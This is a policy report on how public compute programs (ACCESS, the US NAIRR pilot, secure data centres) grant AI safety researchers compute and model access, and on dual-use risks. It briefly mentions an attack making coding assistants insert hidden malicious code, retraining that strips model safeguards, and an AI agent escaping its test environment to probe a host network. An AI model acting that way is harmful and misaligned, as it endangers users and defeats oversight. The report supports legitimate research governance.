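# Terms of access to public research compute for AI safety work

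## What safety researchers need, and what access terms control

Public research compute is computing time that a government owns, pays for or brokers and gives to researchers for free. AI researchers mostly want time on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do the many thousands of simple parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Researchers apply with a project, and successful projects receive an allocation, which is a fixed amount of computing time or of credits for using a company's model. Computing time is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.

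Besides compute, AI safety researchers need access to the models they want to study. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts this access into three levels, black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, a researcher can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access opens all of the internals and lets the researcher retrain the model. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has white-box access and can run or change the model on any suitable machine, regardless of what its maker wants.

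The terms of access are the conditions attached to a compute allocation. They control who may apply, what they may use the compute for, which models they may work on, how their use is monitored, and what they must publish.

Eligibility rules may require a university post or residence in a particular country, and an independent researcher or small nonprofit may not meet either requirement. Open rules do not guarantee broad use. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of US national computing resources between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Purpose rules limit a project to the work described in its application. A company that supplies a model usually adds a usage policy that lists forbidden uses, and enforces it by warning users or by suspending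 or closing their accounts. Rules on models determine whether a researcher gets a small open model or a leading commercial one, and how much of its internals they can inspect. Publication terms can also differ, since one program may require open code and another may let the provider review a paper before it appears.

Monitoring can mean anything from counting GPU-hours to reading what a researcher typed, and it is the least settled technically of the five. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists as an unsolved problem how an administrator could confirm that people use public compute for their stated purpose without exposing their private work and data.

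### What each kind of work needs

Interpretability researchers examine a model's weights and the activity of its artificial neurons to work out how it arrives at its answers. A service that returns only text is close to useless to them, so they study models whose weights are available, as do many other academics. Google released the weights of its language model BERT in 2018. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of papers studying BERT at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. However, a finding about an open model may not hold for a stronger closed one, and nobody outside the closed model's developer can check.

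Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave badly to find its weaknesses. It takes little hardware, and black-box access is enough to start with, although Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that testers who can see the model's internals do it better. Red-teamers most need permission, because usage policies forbid the requests that reveal weaknesses, and a tester risks losing the account halfway through the work. A safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith under stated rules, addresses this risk. Red-teamers also need the model to stay unchanged. Reuel and colleagues point out that companies often replace a model without notice, and then no one can repeat the test.

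A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological or cyber weapons. If a model refuses to answer a question about pathogens, the tester learns very little about what it could reveal to someone who gets around the refusal. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which answers without refusing. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers confined to the commercial product, with its safeguards and query cap, can miss dangerous capabilities and may be unable to run enough trials for a statistically sound result. Evaluators also need time to run their tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

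The size of the allocation matters most for training experiments, because they use the most compute. To find out whether a training method makes a model safer, a researcher has to train models with it and without it, usually several of each.

### How far a GPU-hour goes

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP spent in training measures how much computing went into a model. There are two ways to estimate it. The first starts from the hardware:

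FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

The 3,600 turns hours into seconds. Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for operations per second, and utilisation is the share of that peak that the chip reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because it spends part of its time waiting for data. The other estimate starts from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

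Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and a token is a word or a piece of one. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, with about two to run the token forward through the model and four for the backward pass that works out the corrections. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include both formulas. In a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so neither is very reliable past the first digit.

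By the second formula, training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center GPU, peaks at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites the 38–43% utilisation that Meta reported for Llama 3.1, so 40% is a fair assumption. One GPU-hour then yields 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so training takes about 420 GPU-hours, a little over four days on four H100s.

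One such run is manageable, but comparing five training recipes, with three runs of each to rule out luck, means training fifteen models, which takes about nine weeks on the same four chips. Increasing model size adds even more compute, because larger models are usually trained on more data too, and the compute needed grows with the product of the two. One of the Commission's examples is a language model, tiny by commercial standards, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Training it takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which at the same rate is about 52,000 GPU-hours, or a year and a half on four H100s.

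The formula also shows why two equal allocations can be worth different amounts. The Joint Research Centre puts typical utilisation between 20% and 60%. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that careful setup cut the projected training time of Pythia-1B, a small open model, from 41 days to 18 on four A100s, an older Nvidia chip, without changing the training recipe. For a group without an engineer, technical support with this kind of setup would be worth more than doubling its award.

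### The gap between universities and companies

The best-known account of universities falling behind is the compute-divide study by Besiroglu and colleagues, now dated. From a dataset of 650 notable machine-learning models, they examined the quarter that used the most computing for their time. Academic labs built around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s but only about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up only of company researchers accounted for some 81%. Research topics shifted too, with purely academic teams writing a smaller share of the papers in fields where abstracts mentioned computing more often. This is a correlation, and Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that academics may simply prefer more varied questions, many of which need little hardware. They were concerned about scrutiny, because university researchers have less to lose from bad news about a company's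 model, and the fewer of them who can work at that scale, the fewer outsiders can test what companies claim.

Newer figures show no recovery. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies built 87 and universities, working alone, built one. (This count includes all notable models, not just the largest, so it does not continue the earlier series.) Developers released 45 of the 95 through an interface that lets customers query the model but not download it, and did not release the training code for 80. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The worldwide total had reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*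 (2026).

In a survey that Khandelwal and colleagues ran in April 2024, the typical academic could use about four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more from a cloud company. The survey reached only 50 researchers, through social media and word of mouth, and most of them were doctoral students. Allen and Taufer were still citing it in November 2026, so a new, larger survey is overdue. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed almost 5,900 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose models and also found a median of four GPUs per paper. The projects probably used more than that, since only about one paper in six stated a number, and 46% of the authors who were asked directly reported more GPUs than their paper had.

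In the same study, Hao and colleagues found no strong link between the computing power used for a paper and whether it came from a university or a company. Many industrial papers describe small projects too. Companies use more computing power than universities mainly in the largest projects, which produce the leading models.

Some evidence suggests that the gap matters less than people assume, but it concerns academic work in general rather than safety research. Reuel and colleagues mention a 2023 survey in which most academics did not regard computing as their main constraint. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of leading language-processing conferences, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. However, a researcher who gave up on training experiments long ago may well not feel short of GPUs, and citation counts do not measure whether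 anyone outside a company could have checked its newest model.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) judged that efforts to widen access to compute would help researchers but were unlikely to narrow the divide by much. If so, how public compute is used matters more than how much there is. Besiroglu and colleagues reached the same conclusion. They wanted public compute to favor work that companies have little incentive to do, including interpretability, safety and security, and did not ask for universities to have as much compute as industry.

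### Why the same term can stop a misuser and a tester

Giving safety researchers whatever they ask for is risky because their work is dual-use. The access and results that help someone protect against a harm can also help someone cause it. An evaluator can use a helpful-only model to measure a system's knowledge of how to break into computer networks, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the model would also assist a malicious evaluator who wanted to carry out the break-in. A red-teamer's list of successful prompts can serve as instructions for getting around a model's safeguards. Research that identifies which part of a model produces its refusals also shows what someone could remove to stop the model from refusing.

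A ban on asking a model for weapons information blocks both people who want to build a weapon and researchers measuring whether the model would help them. A ban on retraining blocks both people who want to remove a model's safeguards for malicious use and researchers testing how easily those safeguards can be removed. The provider cannot tell the two groups apart by their requests, because both make the same ones.

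Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and that genuine safety work can also make models more capable. The Joint Research Centre used the same difficulty as an argument against exempting safety techniques when regulators add up a model's training compute.

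A cap on GPU-hours is also a weak filter, because altering an existing large model takes far less compute than building one. The Joint Research Centre calculated the compute for one late stage in the training of Tülu 405B, a large open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in which the developers taught it to prefer more useful answers. The stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, against 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training. At the rate used above, that is around 350 GPU-hours, less than the small model in the example needed, though the job requires many GPUs at once because a model of that size does not fit on four. The purpose in this case was harmless, but a cap low enough to prevent that much retraining would also rule out nearly every training experiment a safety researcher might propose.

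The remaining option is to set rules about the researcher and the setting in which they work. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, logs of who did what, and structured access, in which researchers study a model through a controlled interface without receiving its weights. They think such measures can probably contain the risk. However, they argue largely from practice in other industries, and an arrangement that works for bank auditors may not suit a two-person research group without a security officer.

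Public programs can therefore fail in two opposite ways. Their terms may block independent scrutiny, either by turning away the people most willing to report bad news or by denying them the models and permissions their tests require. Or the terms may create proliferation risk, the added chance that dangerous capabilities reach people who would misuse them. An allocation adds very little risk if it lets someone run a model they could have downloaded anyway, on GPUs they could have rented for a few hundred dollars. Giving an unvetted person a helpful-only version of a leading closed model could add a great deal.

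## Earlier shared facilities: supercomputer time and secure data centres

Public bodies were sharing expensive computers and sensitive material with outside researchers long before anyone asked them for help with AI safety. US supercomputer programs offer free computing time, and their rules are mainly meant to share a scarce resource fairly. Secure data centres let researchers study confidential records, such as tax returns and hospital files, under rules designed mainly to prevent leaks. A program that gives researchers access to both GPUs and risky AI models has to allocate the GPUs fairly and keep the models from leaking.

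### From NSFNET to ACCESS

In the 1980s the US National Science Foundation (NSF) built NSFNET, a network that connected universities with its supercomputers. Partan (1992) posted the new version of the network's acceptable-use policy to a mailing list. Its eleven short clauses allowed "open research and education" at US institutions and let company researchers take part when they were doing open scholarly work. The policy prohibited most other commercial activity and heavy personal use. NSF also expected every network that connected to the NSFNET backbone to write its own rules.

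NSF was worried about congestion. According to a report from around 1990 in the archive of the RFC Editor, which publishes the Internet's technical documents, traffic was growing by 15–20% a month or more, and commercial services regularly asked for access that might have overburdened the network.

Today NSF distributes supercomputer time through its ACCESS program, which replaced XSEDE in 2022. *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) explains that ACCESS handles the applications but does not run the computers, which belong to host sites around the country. The basic terms are the same as in 1992. Researchers can use the computers free for open research, under one national policy and a local policy at each site.

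The program's future is uncertain. Its current funding ends on April 30, 2027, and ACCESS's *NSF ACO Meeting Agenda & Summary* (2026) records that NSF intends to fund key operations for one more year while a new operator takes over.

### Who qualifies

To lead a project, a researcher must be based in the US, be a graduate student or more senior, and belong to a recognized university, nonprofit, company or other organization. ACCESS accepts company researchers only if they will publish their work. Projects can be in any field and have any source of funding. Foreign colleagues with no ties to countries or organizations on certain US government lists can join if the US-based lead does a real share of the work.

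These terms are generous for a small AI safety nonprofit, but they exclude independent researchers. After an NSF notice of July 2025, ACCESS stopped accepting anyone who is self-employed, retired or otherwise unaffiliated, and they can no longer join someone else's project. Everyone needs an email address from their organization, and one team member with a Gmail address blocks all further requests from the project.

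ACCESS says it made the change for research security. An employer gives the program someone to contact when things go wrong, but the rule is a weak test of whether a person can be trusted. It admits a first-year graduate student but excludes an experienced red-teamer who works alone, unless that person has an adjunct post at a university.

### How peer review sizes a request

Researchers apply for credits, which they then exchange for time on a particular machine. One credit is worth one hour of an ordinary processor core on Expanse, a supercomputer in San Diego. The paperwork grows with the award:

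| Project type | Credit limit | What the researcher submits | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | An abstract | Host sites |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | One page | Host sites |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Three pages | Expert panel and host sites |
| Maximize | No general limit | Ten pages, plus data on how fast the code runs | Expert panel, twice a year, and host sites |

The limits come from ACCESS's *Project Types*. For the three smaller types, researchers receive up to half of the credits at the start and the rest after a short progress report.

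For the largest requests, the panel works out how much computing the research question needs. It checks whether the methods suit the question, whether the planned experiments are enough to answer it without being excessive, and whether the code will use the machine efficiently. Applicants must justify the number and length of repeat runs and say what other computers they can use. ACCESS's *Prepare Requests* lists omitting these other computers as grounds for rejection, and gives weak justification of the amount requested as the main reason panels reject or reduce requests. If a funder has already reviewed the science, the panel does not judge it again.

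Reviewers are told to ignore how much time is available. If they recommend more time than the machines can supply, staff first move projects to less busy machines and then cut the awards by a formula that takes more from large awards than from small ones and favors projects with NSF funding. XSEDE (2019) used much the same procedure. Its panel of about 60 volunteers met four times a year. A typical meeting cost $37,600 and covered 150 to 175 proposals, or roughly $215 to $250 per proposal, excluding staff time and the reviewers' unpaid work. Expert review of large awards is therefore cheap compared with the hardware.

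This kind of review suits the training experiments described earlier, because a researcher can say in advance that comparing five recipes takes fifteen runs. It suits exploratory work less well. An interpretability researcher may not know which experiment comes next until the last one has finished. Deems, who used to lead ACCESS's allocations work, acknowledges in *Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education* (2026) that estimates for AI are less precise than for traditional supercomputing. Researchers usually handle this by starting with a small award and upgrading.

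The review criteria do not cover whether the results could be dangerous. Reviewers would judge a proposal to strip the safeguards from an open model on method and efficiency, just as they would a proposal to simulate a galaxy.

### Host sites and misuse

An approved project still needs a host site's agreement. Each site publishes a statement of recommended use for its machines and can approve, reduce or decline an exchange of credits. Some sites add restrictions on foreign collaborators or on who may use special hardware. Sites also set the exchange rate and can require more credits for a busy machine. Purdue University and Indiana University now offer hosted language models as well, so a host site's rules can determine which models a researcher can use and how they access them.

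Users accept ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) when they register and again every twelve months. They may use the machines only for the goals in their approved request, and may not try to get around any security or administrative control. The program, the host site and the project's lead researcher can each suspend a user. Users who break the rules can lose access to every site, and ACCESS reports illegal activity to the authorities.

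The lead researcher does much of the enforcement and must vet each team member, confirm that the account belongs to the right person and remove people who leave. The policy provides for logging but describes no routine check of what people are computing. Oversight is weaker still for science gateways, websites that run calculations on ACCESS machines for people without their own accounts. White and colleagues counted about 35,000 gateway users between September 2022 and December 2023, three times the number who submitted jobs directly. All of a gateway's users appear to the host site as one shared account, and 13 of the 25 gateways supplied no information about their users.

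The ACCESS policy is enough for most science, where the worst likely outcome is wasted time or a stolen password. It suits AI safety work less well because it has no exception for good-faith security testing. If a researcher's AI agent broke out of its test environment and probed the host's network, the researcher would have to rely on the administrator's leniency. The policy also binds users to the terms of any outside software they use through ACCESS, so a company's ban on red-teaming its model could still apply when the model runs on a public machine.

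### Waiting times and scarcity

Small projects start quickly. Deems reports that ACCESS approved 91% of projects and that a typical project in 2024 took about nine days from request to first use of a machine, down from almost thirteen in 2022. The decision usually took less than a day, and most of the delay came afterwards, while researchers chose a machine, got accounts and set up their work.

The largest requests take much longer. The next application window closes on January 31, 2027, for awards that start on April 1. A team that misses it will probably wait until October, if the schedule of the past year continues. That is too slow for anyone who wants to test a model soon after its release.

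Scarcity is harder to judge. XSEDE's sample award letter from 2019 said that requests were more than three times the supply, with GPUs the most oversubscribed. Supply looked far better by December 2024, when ACCESS (2024) announced that 90 large projects had received an average of 90% of what they requested, with capacity to spare. Those projects shared a little over 4 million GPU-hours, or about 44,000 each if split evenly, which is less than the roughly 52,000 needed to train the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

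However, the 90% figure combines GPUs with ordinary processors, and the two can differ widely. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which runs a similar national competition, met 84% of the demand for ordinary computing but only 31% of the demand for GPU time. When GPUs are short, an AI researcher should expect a figure closer to 31%.

Easy entry has not spread use very widely either. White and colleagues found that about 10% of users consumed about 90% of the computing time. Nonprofits can apply, but organizations outside the standard classification of US universities, a group that also includes government laboratories and companies, accounted for less than 6% of users over the decade to 2023.

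### Secure data centres and the Five Safes

Statistical offices hold detailed records on people and firms, which researchers want to study but the law protects. Removing names is often not enough, because a person's age, job and town may identify them. Many offices therefore keep the records on their own servers and have researchers analyse them there.

Felix Ritchie, an economist then at the UK's Office for National Statistics, drew up a framework for such arrangements in the winter of 2002–03, to describe the office's new secure laboratory. The first version had four parts, and a fifth, safe data, came later. The Five Safes, as people now call it, has since spread to other countries, and the task force that planned the US National AI Research Resource also recommended it. It divides the decision to grant access into five questions:

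- Safe projects: is this a proper use of the data?
- Safe people: will the researchers follow the rules, and do they know how to?
- Safe settings: does the place where they work prevent unauthorized use or copying?
- Safe data: how much could the records themselves reveal?
- Safe outputs: could the published results identify anyone?

Suppose an economist in Britain wants to know whether small firms cut their staff's hours after a rise in the minimum wage. She first applies to become an accredited researcher, which requires evidence of statistical training or experience, a course on handling confidential data, a test, and a signed declaration. A panel then reviews her project, including its public benefit and ethics. Once the panel approves it, the secure data centre prepares the payroll records she needs, without names or other direct identifiers.

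Researchers using a secure data centre work on its servers from an approved location. They can run any analysis the software allows, but cannot download the records or copy results to their own computers. When they have a table for a paper, they submit it to the centre's staff, who check it before sending it to them. Researchers who break the rules can lose their accreditation, and deliberately disclosing personal information can be a crime.

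The staff check follows fairly simple rules. Commonly, every figure must describe at least some minimum number of people, often ten. Staff also look for results that are harmless separately but revealing together. If one table shows an average salary of £30,000 for twelve employees, and another shows £28,000 for the same group without the manager, anyone can work out that the manager earns £52,000 (12 × 30,000 − 11 × 28,000). Staff can catch this without being experts in the subject of the research.

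The five parts work together, so a centre can accept more detailed data if it controls its people and settings more tightly. But the framework does not set how strict each part should be, so two centres can follow it and offer very different protection. It also delays researchers at a stage where supercomputer users face no delay. Even after accreditation and project approval, the economist must wait for a check each time she wants to take a result away, and a colleague who wants to reproduce her work must go through the same process.

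### What carries over to AI

Secure data centres' methods for vetting people and projects can be applied to AI safety work with little change. A program could train and accredit an AI evaluator much as a statistical office accredits an economist, and a panel could ask why a project needs a model without safeguards. Accreditation could also be a fairer test than ACCESS's email rule, because it depends on what a person knows and has agreed to. A centre might still want each researcher to have an institution's backing, but it would have better evidence about the individual.

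ACCESS's light checks are probably enough for an open model, but months of accreditation would make sense for a helpful-only version of a leading closed model.

Safe settings carry over in part, through structured access, although a sealed environment is awkward for testing AI agents that need the Internet. Safe data is the hardest of the four entry conditions. A statistical office can blur an age or a postcode and researchers can still answer their question, but an evaluator often needs the model without its safeguards.

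Unlike secure data centres, ACCESS has no policy requiring anyone to check results before researchers take them away. Such a check would work well for some AI results. For example, a statement that a model gave usable answers to 62 of 100 dangerous questions is much like a statistical table, and staff could release it quickly as long as the questions and answers stayed inside the centre.

A trained model is harder to check. Even the 1-billion-parameter model takes up about two gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, and nobody can read through the numbers to see what they contain. If it was trained on confidential records, staff can test it with known attacks that detect whether a particular person's record was in the training data, but a pass means only that those attacks failed. If the concern is a dangerous capability, the checker has to evaluate the model for it, which is itself a research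 project. The result would cover only the model as submitted, and the recipient could retrain it afterwards with a few hundred GPU-hours or less.

Mistakes are also hard to undo. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that models running on someone's own hardware are difficult or impossible to monitor, and that a malicious user can adapt them without being seen. A secure data centre cannot recall a leaked table of data either. That leak exposes the people in the table, but nobody can train the table to do something new, as they can with a model.

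An attack method raises the opposite difficulty, because it may be only a few sentences long and a researcher can memorise it. Reviewers can't use a minimum count to tell a safe method from a harmful one, since the danger depends on whether the method works on other models and whether the developer has fixed the weakness. The people best qualified to judge this often work for the company whose model failed. Unlike statistical staff checking a study of the minimum wage and working hours, the company has a stake in the findings and therefore a reason to delay its review.

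A program could release scores after a quick check, keep risky weights on the host's servers, and hold back attack methods for a fixed period while the developer works on a fix. A fixed period prevents the developer from blocking publication indefinitely. The delay would help less with open models, because copies already downloaded will never receive the fix. This arrangement would also require ACCESS to change, or at least clarify, its terms, because it supports only work intended for open publication and excludes confidential projects. That condition keeps companies from using public machines for private gain, but it gives evaluators no clear instructions for handling findings that are too dangerous to publish.

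## The US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers in the United States free access to computers, data and AI models. NSF leads it with other federal agencies, and companies donate part of what it distributes. It has run as a pilot since January 2024. ACCESS also allocates some of its machines, so for a safety researcher NAIRR mainly adds donated cloud credits and commercial models. Because companies donate resources, they also help decide who receives what.

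### The Task Force's plan

In 2020 Congress ordered a study of whether a national AI research resource was worth building and how to run it. NSF and the White House science office appointed twelve people from government, universities and private organizations to the NAIRR Task Force, which delivered its plan in January 2023. The plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computers, data and other resources.

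The Task Force wanted every user to take a training course each year. It also wanted an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight members to help write criteria for judging proposals and to examine how award holders used their allocations. The criteria were to cover privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, which are relevant to a project that uses medical records but do not address proliferation risk. The board could have taken a wider view, since its brief mentioned "AI risks and blind spots". However, its role was only advisory, and it was required to meet only twice a year, which is too seldom to examine individual proposals.

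The plan also divided NAIRR into two zones, with each project assigned according to the sensitivity of its data. NAIRR-Open would work much like ACCESS, with a single login and light rules. NAIRR-Secure would hold health records and confidential government data on locked-down systems, follow the Five Safes framework, and check anything a researcher wanted to take out. A helpful-only model fits this scheme badly because it may need the tighter controls even if it contains no confidential records. The Task Force described the two zones as a starting point, so a later administrator could add a zone for risky models without departing from the design.

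Two smaller proposals would have helped safety researchers more than the ethics board. The first would have given the director 5–10% of all resources to allocate at their discretion in urgent cases, as governments did for COVID-19 research. A new model that needs testing within days of its release is a similar case. The Task Force also accepted that AI workloads are very hard to estimate in advance and wanted to let projects top up their awards, which would suit exploratory interpretability work.

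### From pilot to operations center

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot. According to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*, the pilot opened with 11 federal agencies and 25 private partners. Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits and Nvidia offered $30 million in support. Katie Antypas, who ran NSF's computing office, told reporters that an outside ethics committee would advise on standards for NAIRR's datasets and other resources.

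The pilot has since grown. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) reports over 400 research teams and educators in the first 18 months, and Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports about 900 after two and a half years.

On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, to set up a permanent operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. The Task Force had budgeted eight or nine times as much for running NAIRR, $55–65 million a year. The two figures don't cover quite the same work, because separately funded teams still handle applications and user support for the pilot. But the gap suggests that the center will have little money for security staff or careful reviews of risky projects.

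NSF is not paying the center to buy computers either. The Task Force had wanted at least one machine that could train a model with 1 trillion parameters. In September 2025 the public machines on NAIRR's list had about 1,360 H100-class GPUs in total, which were shared with other programs. By the formula given earlier, training a conventional trillion-parameter model on 3.3 trillion tokens (as many as in the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example) takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 14 million GPU-hours. That would occupy all those GPUs for about fourteen months, even if they could work as a single machine. NAIRR can therefore support research on large models but is unlikely to produce one.

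The center can change the terms. NSF expects it to set security requirements for users, partners and resources while following principles of openness and transparency. It must also submit a plan for handling allocations within twelve months of the award, around September 2027.

### Safety's place in three calls

NSF has changed how it describes the research it wants. In its first call, the NAIRR Pilot mainly sought projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", a phrase from the title of Biden's order. It listed five kinds of work: testing and validating AI systems, making them more accurate while controlling bias, making them more interpretable and private, protecting them against attacks, and ensuring that they follow societal values and safety guarantees. Alignment, interpretability, red-teaming and evaluation all clearly fit this list. Projects in health care, the environment and other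 fields were a secondary priority.

The next call, which opened on May 6, 2024, listed AI safety alongside cancer treatment, farming and infrastructure, manufacturing, and the environment (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, *NAIRR Program*; University of Rhode Island, *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research*, 2024). By September 2025, when Michael and Middelkoop briefed applicants in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025), the list no longer included the word "safety". President Trump had rescinded Biden's order early that year, though the new administration kept NAIRR and endorsed it in its AI Action Plan.

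| Call | Wording on safety | Place in the list | Project length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call, early 2024 | "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" | Main focus of the call | Up to 6 months |
| May 2024 | "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" | One of five subject areas, beside eight general ones | 12 months |
| September 2025 | "interpretability, security and trust" | Second half of one of six areas | Up to 12 months |

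The wording matters because fit with the focus areas is the first review criterion applicants see, but it probably matters less than the table suggests. The 2025 list still names interpretability, and red-teamers can apply under security. Michael and Middelkoop also gave "benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of a suitable project, which describes many evaluations. Alignment training has lost the most, since no phrase in the list plainly refers to it. A team comparing ways to make a model more honest would have to present its work as research on trust, or as a new AI method for science.

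Safety researchers also benefited from the later calls. The first call gave them six months to finish, which is short for a project that has to train, test and retrain a series of models.

### How much safety work NAIRR has supported

The first call emphasized safety, but even its awards covered a mix of subjects. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported that 27 of the projects would run on NSF-funded machines and eight on systems supported by the Energy Department. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024) listed privacy and language-model safety and security among the projects' subjects. Other teams were mapping permafrost, building a model for aquatic science and identifying farm pests.

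Two of the five projects that NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlights are clearly safety-relevant. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built an attack called MalInstructCoder to test whether someone could make an AI coding assistant insert hidden malicious code while its output looked normal, and found that this was a real risk. The other project, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, uses DeltaAI, a GPU cluster in Illinois, to let researchers examine the internal computations of large models. The fabric may matter more than its single entry in the list implies, because it gives interpretability researchers elsewhere access to models too large for their own machines.

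NSF chose these projects as success stories, so two out of five does not imply a 40% share overall. The review gives no breakdown by topic for the roughly 600 teams that NAIRR had supported by then. By September 2026 NSF was reporting more than 800 research projects, again without a breakdown.

Properly counting NAIRR's safety projects would not be hard. NAIRR publishes the title, abstract and lead researcher of every project, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* has already sorted ordinary NSF grants by trustworthy-AI topic. The operations center could sort NAIRR projects the same way each year. NSF has told the center to tie its measures of success to NAIRR's four goals, one of which is advancing interpretability, security and trust. However, NSF suggested measures such as user numbers, patents, new companies and conference papers, and a center could do well on all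 of them without supporting any safety research.

### An application from start to finish

Suppose a researcher at a small nonprofit in Ohio wants to compare five ways of training a model to resist manipulation. She plans to train the 1-billion-parameter model from the earlier example fifteen times. Each run takes about 420 GPU-hours, so she needs about 6,300 GPU-hours in total.

US nonprofits qualify, as do universities, government bodies, and startups with federal grants. Some other companies may too. Applicants must use their employer's email address, and NAIRR rejects requests from Gmail accounts, so independent researchers face the same barrier as at ACCESS. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the program supplies resources but not research funding, which it expects applicants to have already. A university team can usually rely on salaries and an existing grant,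 but a nonprofit can make little use of free GPUs until it finds a donor to pay the person who will run them.

A good first step for a researcher is a start-up request, which needs only a short form and gets an answer within two weeks. An approved request gives up to three months on one machine, long enough to time a training run.

The full proposal is limited to three pages, plus a CV and references. It must cover the scientific goal, the computing needed, any technical support and the team. The computing request has no fixed upper limit, but reviewers check the arithmetic closely. Michael and Middelkoop recommend as a model one application that bases its estimate on an earlier training run, which used 500 GPU-hours, and proposes about 200 runs divided between two machines. They criticize another for requesting 18,000 hours on four-GPU computers, or 72,000 GPU-hours, when the earlier experiments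 it cites took 1,000 or 2,000.

At least two reviewers then assess the proposal. They consider its fit with the focus areas, the project's readiness, whether the method will work, the need for NAIRR's resources, the team's experience and the estimate of computing time. None of these six criteria concerns misuse, and none reflects the ethics criteria that the Task Force proposed. The form does cover restrictions such as export-controlled code, health records, and proprietary data or outputs. Applicants who expect hazardous results could mention them there, but nothing on the form prompts them to.

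If the reviewers approve, a committee matches the project with a provider and can reduce the award or move the project to a different machine. Some machines are in federal facilities that restrict who can have an account, and these facilities may require each team member to state their citizenship. NAIRR as a whole does not require US citizenship, so a team with foreign students can usually avoid these restrictions by asking for a university machine. Privacy and security rules also differ between providers.

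In May 2024 NSF promised decisions by the end of the month for anyone who applied by the 15th. The FAQ allowed an extra month, and by September 2025 the stated limit was three months, plus one to three weeks to set up accounts. This wait is acceptable for a year of training experiments, but an evaluator who wants to test a new commercial model would get compute after the developer had changed or replaced the model, unless the two-week start-up award was enough.

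### "Open and publishable"

The NAIRR Pilot's first call stated that "all project results must be open and publishable". The 2025 call required results to be open and researchers to share them actively. Teams also file progress reports and a final report.

The duty to publish suits most safety research. An interpretability method or a way of training safer models does more good when other people can use it, and an evaluation is more convincing when they can repeat it. The duty may help safety researchers most by protecting them when a company or an official dislikes a finding, because they can point to terms that oblige them to publish it.

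The difficulty arises with a small group of results that would directly help someone cause harm, including working prompts that defeat a widely used model's safeguards, the weights of a model retrained to answer dangerous questions, and a model's correct answers about making a pathogen more infectious. Such results can also come from ordinary science. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes a 5,000-hour award to the Nobel laureate David Baker, whose team is training AI to model how antibodies and other proteins interact. This work has clear medical value, but the same publication rule would apply if a team doing similar work discovered that its model could also help design a toxin.

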